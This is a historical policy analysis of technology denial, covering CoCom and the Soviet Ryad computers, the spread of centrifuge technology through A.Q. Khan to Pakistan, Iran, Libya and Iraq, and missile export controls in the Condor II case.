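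There is strong evidence that Western export controls leaked. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was narrow, but that by the 1970s its members were requesting thousands of exceptions a year. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The Pentagon calculated, using documents from a KGB source, that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

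That estimate is hard to reconcile with the Ryad evidence, which shows components falling further behind over the same period. Both could be right if the best chips went to weapons and civilian computers got what was left. The CIA had noticed such competition for chips in 1973. But the Pentagon, which was arguing for stricter controls at the time, had a reason to emphasize the damage from leaks, and Przhijalkovskiy had a reason to blame his suppliers. If the Pentagon was right, stolen and smuggled production equipment saved the Soviet Union several years, which would be a strong reason to control it.

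Ryad only partly supports the view in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that access to technology wasn't the main Soviet problem. Soviet engineers had trouble using the designs and software they obtained, but in the early 1970s they also couldn't find anyone to sell them a complete chip plant. The same article mentions that American and West German firms later helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory, so this barrier weakened over time.

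Western governments had much less success in keeping explicit knowledge from Ryad, and may have had no chance of doing so. IBM had thousands of customers worldwide, and Soviet specialists could take part in SHARE, the club in which IBM's users exchanged programs. Goodman thought a serious attempt to stop the flow of software and manuals would have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union. Denying tacit knowledge was more practical. IBM was interested in working with the ministry that ran Ryad and held talks with it in the mid-1970s, but the American government didn't approve, and the talks ended in 1979 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

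Ryad is therefore fairly clear evidence that a country without good factories can't keep up, even with good designs. The case doesn't show how much of the lag came from CoCom's embargo and how much from inexperience and bad management, and no Soviet ally offers a clean comparison. East Germany built better Ryads under the same embargo and also had a planned economy, but it had a more skilled industry and easier access to West German technology.

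If central planning, rather than CoCom, caused most of the Soviet lag, a similar embargo should do less to a country with a better economy. *Hard Then, Harder Now* makes this argument about China, whose firms have been much better at absorbing foreign technology. When the Chinese chipmaker SMIC couldn't buy the most advanced lithography machines, it imported more of an older type and used them to make chips only a generation or so behind the best, though a smaller share were usable. Soviet factories never managed anything comparable. But SMIC still relied on imported equipment, so its success doesn't show what it could have done if suppliers had withheld the older machines too.

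## How centrifuge technology reached Pakistan despite secrecy and export controls

Pakistan had far less industry than the Soviet Union, but it turned foreign centrifuge designs into a working enrichment plant, largely because it could buy the parts it couldn't make. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium, to a low level for power stations or a high level for bombs. They worried governments because a centrifuge plant is small, uses little electricity and can look like any other factory. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) adds that a country with nuclear power stations has a legitimate reason to own one.

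### Zippe brings the design west

The United States had tried centrifuges during the Second World War. Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, led the work, and in 1941 it received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, the method the Americans eventually used. But Beams's machines kept breaking down, and the Manhattan Project dropped them in 1944.

Captured German and Austrian scientists solved the problem in the Soviet Union. Progress was slow at first, and a returned prisoner told the CIA that one of the Germans doubted the method would ever work on an industrial scale. By the mid-1950s, though, Max Steenbeck and the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe had a simple machine that ran reliably. In *Zippe's Centrifuges*, a summary of Kemp's research, the historian Wellerstein (2012) says there was no real "secret" to it, because the solutions were older than the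 Manhattan Project and Beams hadn't found them. If Kemp is right, the United States had the strongest industry in the world but went without centrifuges because it lacked the know-how.

The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956, and American intelligence soon found him. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear program, brought him to Washington in early 1957, where he described the Soviet work in full. The next year it recruited him to repeat the work at Beams's university. The AEC then paid Union Carbide, its contractor at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, to develop the machine further. Within 15 months, a team of at most 15 people had learned to make all the components and run a cascade, a group of connected centrifuges.

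American scientists evidently learned much more from working with Zippe than from the earlier intelligence reports, which included a diagram of a centrifuge. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those reports described the project before it had made much progress. Zippe's progress reports from Virginia, which included diagrams and photographs, seem to have been unclassified, so the United States helped to spread the design shortly before it tried to keep it secret.

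### The attempt to make centrifuges secret

In February 1960, AEC officials told the White House, the CIA and other agencies that about 20 countries could build a centrifuge plant large enough for some ten bombs a year. Burr (2015) writes in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* that the AEC had already decided to classify American research, but this would achieve little by itself because West Germany, which had the most advanced program the AEC knew of, worked openly. The Dutch program was also outside American control. Kleemans, in a history of nuclear secrecy in Cold War Europe, notes that the relationship had changed greatly since 1946, when the Dutch were asking the Americans for classified information.

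Secretary of State Christian Herter wanted the Europeans to classify their research too. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, foresaw "terrible problems" because West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons, and secret nuclear research would make it appear to be breaking that promise. German companies might also suspect that Washington was protecting its near-monopoly on reactor fuel.

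The talks in July 1960 went better than the Americans expected, and both governments were willing to classify new work. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, warned that the Germans had already published a lot, including data on cascades. But they hadn't released the practical know-how, and Kistemaker thought withholding it might be crucial. British officials were less hopeful, and thought the published information might already be enough to build an inefficient plant that could still produce bomb material.

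Then someone leaked the talks to the trade publication *Nucleonics Week*. A German diplomat complained that if this was what the Americans called classification, his government might be better off without it. In October, The New York Times and The Washington Post ran the story on their front pages, and Time's *Atoms at Retail* said that "Mao, Castro, Nasser or whoever" might soon have a bomb. The campaign for secrecy had publicized the centrifuge worldwide. West Germany classified its new research anyway and publicly blamed the Americans for the decision. The Dutch followed in early 1961.

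Wellerstein writes that American secrecy left European scientists with more freedom, but that was true only of their work before this "gentlemen's agreement". AEC chairman John McCone had told Congress that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying". Charles Sullivan, one of Herter's advisers, described the narrower aim of protecting any further developments. The Americans strictly limited access to their own centrifuge work, clearing only about 600 people through 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

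Brazil gave officials some reason to think that know-how was worth guarding. American occupation authorities had stopped a German firm from selling it three centrifuges in 1954, but Brazil got them a few years later, after West Germany regained control of its exports. Senator Albert Gore asked the AEC's director of classification, Charles Marshall, whether Brazil was really incapable of copying something it had bought. Marshall said Brazil couldn't copy it because it lacked the knowledge. Brazil didn't announce that it had enriched uranium until 1987, which fits Marshall's answer, although the delay may also reflect how little effort it made.

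### What Union Carbide thought the knowledge was worth

Officials also wanted to know how much time secrecy could gain. Union Carbide's analysts had made a first estimate in 1960, and Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964), in *Nth Power Evaluation*, revised it for countries at three levels of industry. They estimated the time each would need to produce a first weapon, with and without knowledge of American centrifuge work. The example countries in this table come from the 1960 study:

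| Type of country | Years without the knowledge | Years with it | Foreign help needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 8 | 5 | None |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | About 9 | About 7 | Some imported equipment |
| Least industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | Could not do it | About 9 | Advisers, finished centrifuges and most other equipment |

The analysts used "knowledge" to mean the details of a particular centrifuge model. A country that had them would still need to learn how to make the machines, run them together and build a plant. The details would save an industrial country three of its eight years and an intermediate country two of its nine. The intermediate country would save less, presumably because it would spend more of its time on problems the details didn't solve.

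The least industrial countries needed centrifuge knowledge, but they could not use it without advisers and imported equipment, or use the equipment without the knowledge. For these countries, the value of secrecy therefore cannot be measured separately from that of export controls. Levin and colleagues recommended keeping both, with the export controls covering advanced centrifuges and critical components. They most wanted to protect future research, because they expected better machines to cut the cost of a plant by as much as 75 percent.

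All of these numbers are forecasts. The analysts estimated what the United States would need and adjusted that for each country's industrial capability, so the differences between the groups are largely assumptions. The 1960 study estimated about five years for an industrial country, 6.5 for an intermediate one and eight for a non-industrial one with outside help. Kemp's two-year average for a simple centrifuge suggests that the forecasters may have underestimated other countries, although their figures cover all the work needed to build a bomb.

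Levin and colleagues also thought secrecy could change which route a country chose. Because the open literature explained how to build a reactor and make plutonium, a country with no centrifuge program and no access to anyone else's would probably take that route, as Pakistan did at first.

### Khan in the Netherlands

In January 1972, a month after Pakistan lost its eastern half in a war with India, its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, told a meeting of scientists to build a bomb within three years. Pakistan originally planned to buy a plant from France for extracting plutonium and use the experience to build another at home, according to *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them* (Perkovich, 2006). After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, supplier governments became stricter, and France began to insist on international inspections.

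That September, Bhutto received a letter offering help from A.Q. Khan, who was living in the Netherlands. Khan had worked since May 1972 for FDO, an engineering firm with contracts from the Dutch partner in Urenco, the enrichment consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Laufer (2005) reports in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that within a week of starting, Khan visited the Urenco plant at Almelo without official clearance. In late 1974, after writing to Bhutto, he spent 16 days there unsupervised, translating documents about the more advanced German centrifuges.

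The secrecy rules would have prevented this if the Dutch had followed them. Under the Urenco treaty, the three governments had to approve access to confidential information by a citizen of any other country, and nobody asked them about Khan. Nonproarchive's *Part 1*, a summary of a British government file on the affair, attributes his work on secret documents to a misunderstanding about his clearance. His employer also let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. More generally, the file suggests that officials were wrong to assume anyone with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge designs, because the vetting was not set up to prevent proliferation.

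Accounts differ on how much warning the Dutch had. According to the British file, there were no grounds for thinking that Khan was collecting information for Pakistan before 1974. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he was hired, because he asked about matters unrelated to his job. Khan later asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings for him. FDO moved him off enrichment work in October 1975, and in December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

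The Dutch government took decades to publish most of what it knew. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch archive on nuclear power, the inquiry published in 1980 couldn't prove that Khan had deliberately taken secrets, but found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained them through him. The government didn't release the original 1979 report by the Bos working group until December 2005, when evidence from international investigations in Iran and Libya had already strengthened the case. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* says that investigators now believe Khan obtained designs for several Urenco machines. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict two years later because he hadn't received a proper summons.

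### Buying the parts

Pakistan started buying centrifuge components in August 1975, four months before Khan left the Netherlands. A physicist at its embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company about inverters, which control the centrifuge motors. More orders followed, many to Dutch firms that Khan knew. The orders included 6,200 steel tubes, and Khan visited the factory that made them. He could still travel to the Netherlands because the authorities didn't grasp until 1979 how serious his actions had been.

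Many of these sales were legal. Albright and Hinderstein write in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that Khan's network exploited weak export controls and found suppliers even in countries that belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. British controls, for example, covered goods specially designed for nuclear plants, but ordinary factories also used inverters. In December 1979, members of the House of Commons discussed reports that a dummy company in Wales had bought British inverters and sent them to Pakistan (Hansard, 1979). The energy minister, Norman Lamont, wouldn't discuss individual companies, but said that exporting general-purpose goods that needed no license was not illegal.

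Britain began requiring licenses for the relevant inverters in November 1978, and early the next year it extended the rule to their components and to equipment for making centrifuge parts. Pakistan had first enriched uranium in April 1978, which showed that its machines worked. The British control came seven months after that and more than three years after the first purchases. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no list of dual-use goods until 1992. Perkovich thinks this slowness is almost unavoidable, because governments must agree on each new restriction and then enforce it, while a determined buyer can change its orders much sooner.

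According to Laufer, Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s, nine or ten years after Khan's return. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) says Pakistan had "almost no indigenous industrial capabilities", which would put it in or near Union Carbide's lowest group. The forecast for that group was about nine years, given knowledge, advisers and imported equipment.

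The match is probably partly luck. The forecast covered the time needed to build a finished weapon, and Perkovich dates Pakistan's first rudimentary weapon capability to 1987, 11 years after Khan returned and 15 years after Bhutto's meeting. The comparison also can't show how many years the theft saved, because Union Carbide expected a country in that group to fail without outside knowledge. It suggests only that stolen designs and a supply of foreign parts didn't make the job quick.

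### What each lapse contributed

The drawings seem to have mattered most in leading Pakistan to choose centrifuges. Bhutto put Khan in charge of a separate enrichment project in July 1976, while the plutonium plan was running into trouble. Without Khan's offer, Pakistan might have kept trying to make plutonium, as Union Carbide's analysts would have expected. The drawings would also have shown Pakistan's buyers what to order. But Burr notes that Pakistan had other sources of information, and Zippe's simpler design was already in unclassified reports. If Kemp's survey of centrifuge programs is a fair guide, a competent team might have managed with those instead of the drawings.

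The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, describes Khan's list of suppliers as perhaps more important than the drawings he took. It quotes him as saying that his "intimate knowledge of various countries and their manufacturing firms was an asset". Khan liked to take credit for the program, but here he admitted that it depended on foreign companies. The Labour politician Tam Dalyell, who had called the Commons debate, also thought knowing where to buy parts was possibly the most important thing Khan had acquired.

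A list of suppliers is an unusual kind of know-how because it is useful only while the suppliers are free to sell. Much of the damage from the theft of the list therefore depended on gaps in export controls. If Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had controlled the right parts in 1975, the list would have been much less useful to Pakistan, or might have helped investigators work out whom to warn.

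The value of Khan's own experience is harder to judge. He was a metallurgist who worked on strengthening metal centrifuge parts, and he had spent more than three years around people who made them work. That probably helped him tell good components from bad ones. Khan said his team had working prototypes within two years, and the first enrichment in April 1978 roughly supports this. But after returning home he kept asking Urenco staff and contractors for more information, sometimes through other people, so the documents and knowledge he brought back were evidently not enough.

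Pakistan needed the imported components most of all. Burr concludes that espionage alone was not enough to give Pakistan a nuclear capability, and Dalyell told Parliament that Pakistan couldn't conceivably have made some of the parts itself. Soviet computer designers had the same problem, but Pakistan needed far fewer parts than a computer industry did and found firms willing to sell them.

### Whether parts controls could still have stopped the program

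One reading of these events is that secrecy failed first and little could be done afterward. Nobody could take back the blueprints, and Perkovich writes that American intelligence learned of the enrichment project too late to block key designs and prototypes. Kemp's doubts about technology controls give this reading only limited support, because they are based largely on countries that could make their own parts, and Pakistan mostly couldn't.

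Dalyell thought there had been a real chance to stop the purchases. He argued that if the Dutch had told their partners what they knew, British officials might have realized much sooner why Pakistan wanted inverters. Even in December 1979, he hoped it might not be too late to deny Pakistan certain key parts. The dates give this some support, because although Pakistan had enriched a little uranium by then, it was still importing components and needed roughly another five years to produce enough for a bomb. A strict embargo could still have slowed it.

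The French plutonium plant shows that Western governments could stop a sale when they tried. The United States pressed France and Pakistan to give up the deal, offering Pakistan 110 attack aircraft in return, and France pulled out in August 1978. Persuading one government was enough because the sale was of one very large plant from one state-backed company. Centrifuge parts came from many small firms in Europe, North America and elsewhere. Flynn's argument for controlling chipmaking equipment, which only a few companies can make, would have applied well to the French plant but poorly to centrifuge parts.

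The end of the plutonium plan in 1978 gave Khan's centrifuge project a boost, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East. The Americans had spent years closing the plutonium route while Khan was buying what he needed for centrifuges. Closing it was still worthwhile, since Pakistan might otherwise have had both routes much earlier, but it delayed the bomb less than it delayed the plant.

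Parts controls never got a proper test after that, because Washington had other priorities. The United States cut off economic and military aid in April 1979 after learning about the enrichment plant, but in December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army. From 1986 through 1989, the president certified every year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device, which allowed aid to continue and, Perkovich writes, made some nonproliferation officials uncomfortable. The certifications stopped in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. The National Security Archive calls the American effort against the program "half-hearted". According to Laufer, American intelligence officials who wanted to keep watching Khan twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him.

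Pakistan is therefore weak evidence that parts controls can't work. But Perkovich doubts that a greater American effort would have been enough, since China was helping Pakistan with the bomb itself and the small suppliers were spread across many countries. He also thinks Pakistan's leaders were so determined to match India that nothing would have persuaded them to stop. If he is right, stricter controls on parts could have delayed Pakistan's bomb by several more years but probably not prevented it.

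## What Iran, Libya and Iraq did with bought centrifuge technology

After A.Q. Khan bought the parts for Pakistan's centrifuge program, he started selling the same technology to other countries. Iran and Libya each dealt with him for more than a decade, while Iraq got German centrifuge technology from other suppliers in the late 1980s. The three countries differed greatly in their ability to use what they bought, so comparing them gives some idea of how much such a purchase helps a buyer with few people or factories to make use of it.

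### Khan's network turns to exports

*The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how Khan and his associates slowly turned Pakistan's import network into an exporter. By the late 1990s they could sell whole centrifuges, the means to make more of them, and a bomb design. They mainly wanted money, though Khan also resented Western controls on nuclear technology. In the late 1980s he and his colleagues published journal articles containing centrifuge details that Western governments considered classified, and these articles may also have served as advertising.

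The network sold two centrifuge models, the P-1, an early Pakistani machine based on a Urenco design, and the more advanced P-2. Pakistan had replaced its P-1s by the mid-1990s, so some of what the network sold was surplus. Khan later named Iran, Libya and North Korea as his main customers, but outsiders know too little about North Korea's purchases for a useful comparison.

### Iran

Iran turned to the black market in the mid-1980s, after its open attempts to buy most of the nuclear technology it wanted had failed. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007) gives Iran's account, in which the network delivered P-1 centrifuge drawings and some components of two disassembled machines in 1987. openDemocracy puts the price of the designs at about $3 million.

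Iran said that for the next six years only three researchers worked on the project, and that they didn't ask the network for help with their technical problems. Iran had a reason to make a secret program look small. The IAEA called this part of the account "not inconsistent" with its findings, which is how it describes a statement when it has no credible evidence against it but too little information to confirm it.

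Iran and the network resumed business in 1993, and more P-1 equipment arrived between 1994 and 1996. Iran still had trouble making components and reliable centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein report that Iranian officials met with the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999. Many of the parts Iran had bought were of poor quality, and in 1996 the network gave it a full set of general P-2 drawings as compensation. Iran said it did no work on the P-2 until 2002 because it couldn't yet make the machines. The IAEA doubted this at first, but it reported in 2007 that it had found no credible evidence that Iran had bought P-2 machines or parts in the meantime.

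Iran finally ran P-1s successfully at the end of the 1990s and decided to build an enrichment plant at Natanz. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Ambitions and US Policy Options*, it installed up to 200 centrifuges there in 2002 and 2003, then suspended enrichment from October 2003 until February 2006. In April 2006, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges*, it began enriching uranium in a cascade of 164 centrifuges.

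The 19 years from the first drawings to that cascade are therefore a poor measure of how hard the job was. Iran barely tried for the first six years, if its account is true, and the suspension took up more than two years at the end. That leaves about a decade of more serious work, though few people worked on the project until 1997.

The purchases saved Iran much of the research needed to find a working design. Inspectors who saw its centrifuges in February 2003 immediately recognized a Dutch design, with some distinctive changes. Albright and Hinderstein conclude that even a few drawings and components would have let Iran skip many difficult steps. Iran still had to learn to manufacture the machines, much as Soviet engineers did after reading IBM's manuals. Once it had learned, it could expand quickly. By November 2007 it was running 18 cascades of 164 machines, though they were processing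 less uranium than the IAEA expected from a plant of that design.

Iran's work on the P-2 also shows that it still depended on some imports. The private contractor who took it on in 2002 could get nearly all his materials inside the country. But when he tried to order tens of thousands of one foreign component, the suppliers cancelled the orders, possibly because of export controls.

In June 2025, Israeli and American air strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except possibly one at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that the IAEA still can't verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent,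 a short technical step from weapons grade.

### Libya

Libya started working on centrifuges earlier than Iran. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) describes a foreign expert who helped Libyan technicians develop centrifuges from the early 1980s until 1992. Libya said they never produced one that worked.

Khan first offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. The senior official who met him thought the country didn't have the people or the industry for it, and Libya declined. Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that Libya admitted to the meeting only after members of Khan's network had told the IAEA about their early contacts with Libya.

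By the end of the decade Libya had changed its mind. In January 1991 it received some P-1 drawings and components, but its officials decided the information was not worth what they had paid. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya, and much of the equipment it had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. The IAEA concluded that most of what the network delivered to Iran from 1994 to 1996 had originally been ordered by Libya. The embargo on Libya seems to have left the network with centrifuge equipment it could sell to Iran.

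Libya went back to the network in 1995 and bought on a much larger scale. In 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1s and components for 200 more. It didn't successfully test a single machine until October 2000, more than three years after deliveries began. It then started installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but it had not finished even the smallest when it moved the equipment in April 2002 for security reasons.

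Meanwhile, Libya had ordered 10,000 P-2s and all the equipment to run them. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that the order required about a million components, and that the finished plant could have produced enough uranium for more than ten bombs a year. The network subcontracted the manufacturing to suppliers in many countries. Large numbers of components began arriving in December 2002, but the IAEA found that they included no rotating parts, so Libya couldn't assemble a complete centrifuge from them.

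The network also sold Libya documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon, which Libyan officials later reportedly handed to inspectors. Libya said it had done nothing with them. The IAEA found no sign of weapons work and judged that Libya could not design or make weapon components.

Libya bought teaching as well as equipment. Much of the teaching came from Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss supplier who had known Khan since the 1970s, and his sons Urs and Marco. In *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology*, Albright (2023) writes that the Khan network gave the family a lot of technical help, and the family later gave the Libyan program technical data and training. Albright considers this assistance critical to the program and says it was "all but invisible to authorities for many years".

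The three Tinners pleaded guilty to knowingly helping Libya's weapons program from the late 1990s until June 2003, when they signed a contract with a CIA front company. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, report trial evidence that the family received 25.6 million Swiss francs, mostly from Khan's chief partner, B.S.A. Tahir.

In 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of about 900,000 computer files that investigators had seized. Some of the material was permanently lost, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011). But investigators had already shared evidence with other governments, and enough copies turned up in archives for prosecutors to rebuild their case. Albright and Rietz mention suspicions that the Tinner family still had centrifuge and weapon designs.

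The training didn't make up for Libya's lack of skilled people. Braut-Hegghammer found that scientists often failed to show up for work, and that the government couldn't easily fire them because they were so few. The government hired foreigners, including Egyptians who went on strike during Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt. Some expensive equipment broke and nobody could repair it. Staff left other equipment in its boxes because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would damage it. Sand clogged the pipes of Libya's Soviet research reactor.

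In October 2003, American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. They missed one container of P-2 components, according to the Arms Control Association. Libya announced in December that it was giving up its nuclear weapons program, and early the next year Pakistan arrested Khan.

Accounts differ on how close Libya might have come without the seizure. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have been producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the end of the decade, because the network had promised a complete plant and help in running it. Braut-Hegghammer writes that the program "never even got close". Her view seems more convincing, since Libya couldn't connect nine centrifuges in about a year and a half, and a plant of 10,000 would have been far harder to run. Still, if the network had installed and operated everything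 itself, it might have needed less from the Libyans.

### Iraq

Iraq also began by deciding that centrifuges were too difficult. After Israel bombed Iraq's French-built reactor in June 1981, Iraqi scientists compared ways to enrich uranium and chose electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb. According to Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, they chose it because the United States had declassified much of the technology, export control lists didn't cover the main equipment, and its large stationary machines suited inexperienced engineers. Weak controls on both know-how and hardware thus helped determine Iraq's route. That route was slow, and by August 1990 the first production plant was at least a year behind schedule.

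Iraq's centrifuge work sped up after August 1987, when a research group split from the main enrichment program after a quarrel and moved to a new site under Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. Kamel's ministry already dealt with German businessmen who supplied Iraq's conventional weapons and missile factories, and these businessmen introduced the group to German centrifuge experts. Braut-Hegghammer notes that Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help.

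Albright judges that the Germans' help from 1988 to 1990 was "key to Iraq's steady progress" in developing and manufacturing centrifuges. On exportcontrols.info, a lawyer who defended several of the German exporters wrote that they had supplied know-how and technical information, some of it secret, along with the machinery, and that this saved Iraq money on research. One client, Karl Heinz Schaab, faced treason charges for acts he had often committed with Bruno Stemmler, another German. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, on the same site, recounts that in June 1999 the court narrowed the case to the classified centrifuge documents Schaab had supplied. Iraq got documents, machines and experts at about the same time, so it's hard to say how much it would have achieved with only one or two of them.

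In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary told Iraqi intelligence that Khan would provide a bomb design and help with enrichment. Officials in the weapons program suspected a sting, but rather than refuse, they recommended asking for a sample. Former leaders of the program later told inspectors that no sample ever came. Albright and Hinderstein think there may not have been enough time before the Gulf War.

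Iraq was also losing its other foreign supplies by then. Friedrich Tinner sent goods to its centrifuge program in 1990, but Jordan impounded them under the UN embargo. When the bombing began in January 1991, Iraq was still a few years from a working centrifuge plant.

Iraq's experience after the war gives some support to hardware denial. Inspectors destroyed its nuclear facilities, but its specialists kept their knowledge. The CIA estimated in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, and that it could produce enough material for a bomb in five to seven years if sanctions and inspections ended. Inspectors left in 1998, and in an October 2002 update to his study, Albright was deeply concerned that Iraq was making progress again. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had not restarted the program. The loss of its equipment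 had mattered a great deal, though fear of discovery probably did too.

### What explains the differences

| | Iran | Libya | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | P-1 in 1987, P-2 in 1996 | P-1 in 1991 | Classified German documents, late 1980s |
| Machines and parts | Parts of two P-1s in 1987, more P-1 equipment in 1994–96 | 20 P-1s and parts for 200 in 1997, incomplete P-2 parts from 2002 | German machinery, late 1980s |
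| Foreign experts | 13 meetings with the network, 1994–99 | One expert until 1992, later training from the network | German engineers, 1988–90 |
| Result | Successful tests in the late 1990s, first 164-machine cascade in 2006 | One successful test by October 2000, no complete cascade by 2003 | A few years short of a working plant in 1991 |

Hardware explains little of the contrast between Iran and Libya. Both took roughly three to five years after their first large deliveries to run a centrifuge successfully, even though Libya's arrived assembled. They differed more in what they did next. Iran could make components in domestic workshops, most of them owned by its military industries, and had up to 200 machines installed by 2003. Libya was still waiting for its supplier to send the rotating parts. Denying hardware would therefore have hurt Libya more, but Libya was also the country least likely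 to succeed even without denial.

Documents explain even less of the difference between the three countries, because all three had them. Iran got no use from the P-2 drawings for six years, and Libya apparently did nothing with its bomb design. Good drawings may have saved time later, once a country had engineers who could follow them.

Foreign experts are a better explanation for Iraq's speed. In roughly its first three years of serious centrifuge work, Iraq had regular help from experienced Germans and made steady progress. Iran had three researchers and no outside advice in its first six years, and did not come close to a working machine. But Libya had a resident foreign expert for about a decade without result. He may not have been very good, or he may have had nobody capable to teach. Iran and Iraq also differed in how hard they were trying, so the experts don't explain all of the difference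 between them.

Domestic organization is the best explanation for Libya's failure, since Libya had drawings, machines, experts and money, and still failed. It explains Iran and Iraq less well. Braut-Hegghammer considers Iran a strong state, but Iran took much longer to make serious progress than Iraq, whose program suffered from infighting. Iraq's reorganization in 1987 may have helped, but the Germans arrived so soon afterward that its effect can't be separated from theirs.

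Domestic capacity seems to matter most, with foreign experts able to speed up a program if the country already has engineers to learn from them. Three cases are too few to establish this, because the programs also differed in their budgets, their leaders' determination and the strictness of export controls at the time. War stopped Iraq's program after less than four years, so there is only a forecast by inspectors of what it would have achieved, whereas Iran had a plant that ran. Nobody knows whether Iraq would have had the same trouble with cascades as Libya.

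The Iranian and Libyan cases are not separate tests of export controls. Iran's progress in the late 1990s depended partly on equipment that Libya had ordered and never collected, so the embargo that held back Libya's program helped Iran's.

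## Missile controls: Condor II and India's cryogenic engine

Khan's customers usually got drawings, machines and teaching from the same sellers, so it is hard to tell from their programs how much each one helped. Two missile cases make these somewhat easier to separate. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq tried to build a missile called Condor II with Western European engineers and equipment, and the project collapsed before they had a finished design. India bought complete Russian rocket engines after Russia, under American pressure, had refused to teach it how to make them.

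### What the regime controls

The American officials who planned the MTCR in 1983 wanted to stop missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a policy brief by Tom Karako, reproduces an account of how they chose the limits. A specialist at the Livermore laboratory estimated that the lightest bomb a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The officials also thought a missile in Korea, the smallest likely theater of war, would need a range of about 300 kilometers to interest military planners. Category I, the more tightly controlled of the regime's two categories, therefore covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers.

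The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) also covers rockets that launch satellites, because they use much of the same technology as missiles. Its members declared in the guidelines that they didn't aim to impede national space programs, as long as those programs couldn't help deliver weapons of mass destruction. That condition is hard for any country with a large rocket to meet.

Members also agreed to control design and production technology as strictly as equipment, as far as their national laws allow. But under the MTCR annex, a government that approves the export of an item also approves the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain and repair it. A buyer can therefore learn to use an engine without learning to make one, which is roughly what India got.

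### Condor II

Argentina began work on Condor II after losing the 1982 Falklands War, where its air force struggled to fight far out at sea. Argentina wanted a missile that could carry 500 kilograms about 1,000 kilometers, far enough to hit the islands from the mainland. Egypt and Iraq wanted one that could reach Israel. According to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Iraq agreed to provide just over three-quarters of the money and Egypt acted as a middleman in acquiring technology. Argentina hosted the work and contributed the European contacts it had made while developing a smaller missile, Condor I.

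The German aerospace firm Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm (MBB) designed Condor I and supplied most of the technical expertise for Condor II. According to another NTI fact sheet, Argentina could not have built the missile alone. More than 150 Western European engineers contributed to it.

The partners hoped eventually to do without these suppliers. The CIA reported that Egypt's defense ministry wanted to produce missiles rather than buy them, partly to avoid depending on foreigners. An American official quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *Egypt’s Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea* described a plan to develop the missile in Argentina and then pass "the cookbook" to Egypt and Iraq.

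A rehearsal in 1988 revealed serious technical problems. Argentina had made five prototypes by 1990, but engineers never got the guidance system to work properly. The missile apparently never flew, although FAS's *Missile Programs* mentions an Argentine press account of a test in March 1989.

Iraq obtained a factory for the Condor II but no missiles. Argentina's defense minister told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that the Iraqi and Argentine plants seemed identical. According to FAS's *Badr-2000*, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported advanced equipment for making the missile's first stage, but they believed it had acquired nothing for producing the guidance system or launchers. Equipment for making one part of the missile was of little use without the means to make the rest. Iraq also had less than two years to work on the project alone before it invaded Kuwait, and might have got further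 with more time.

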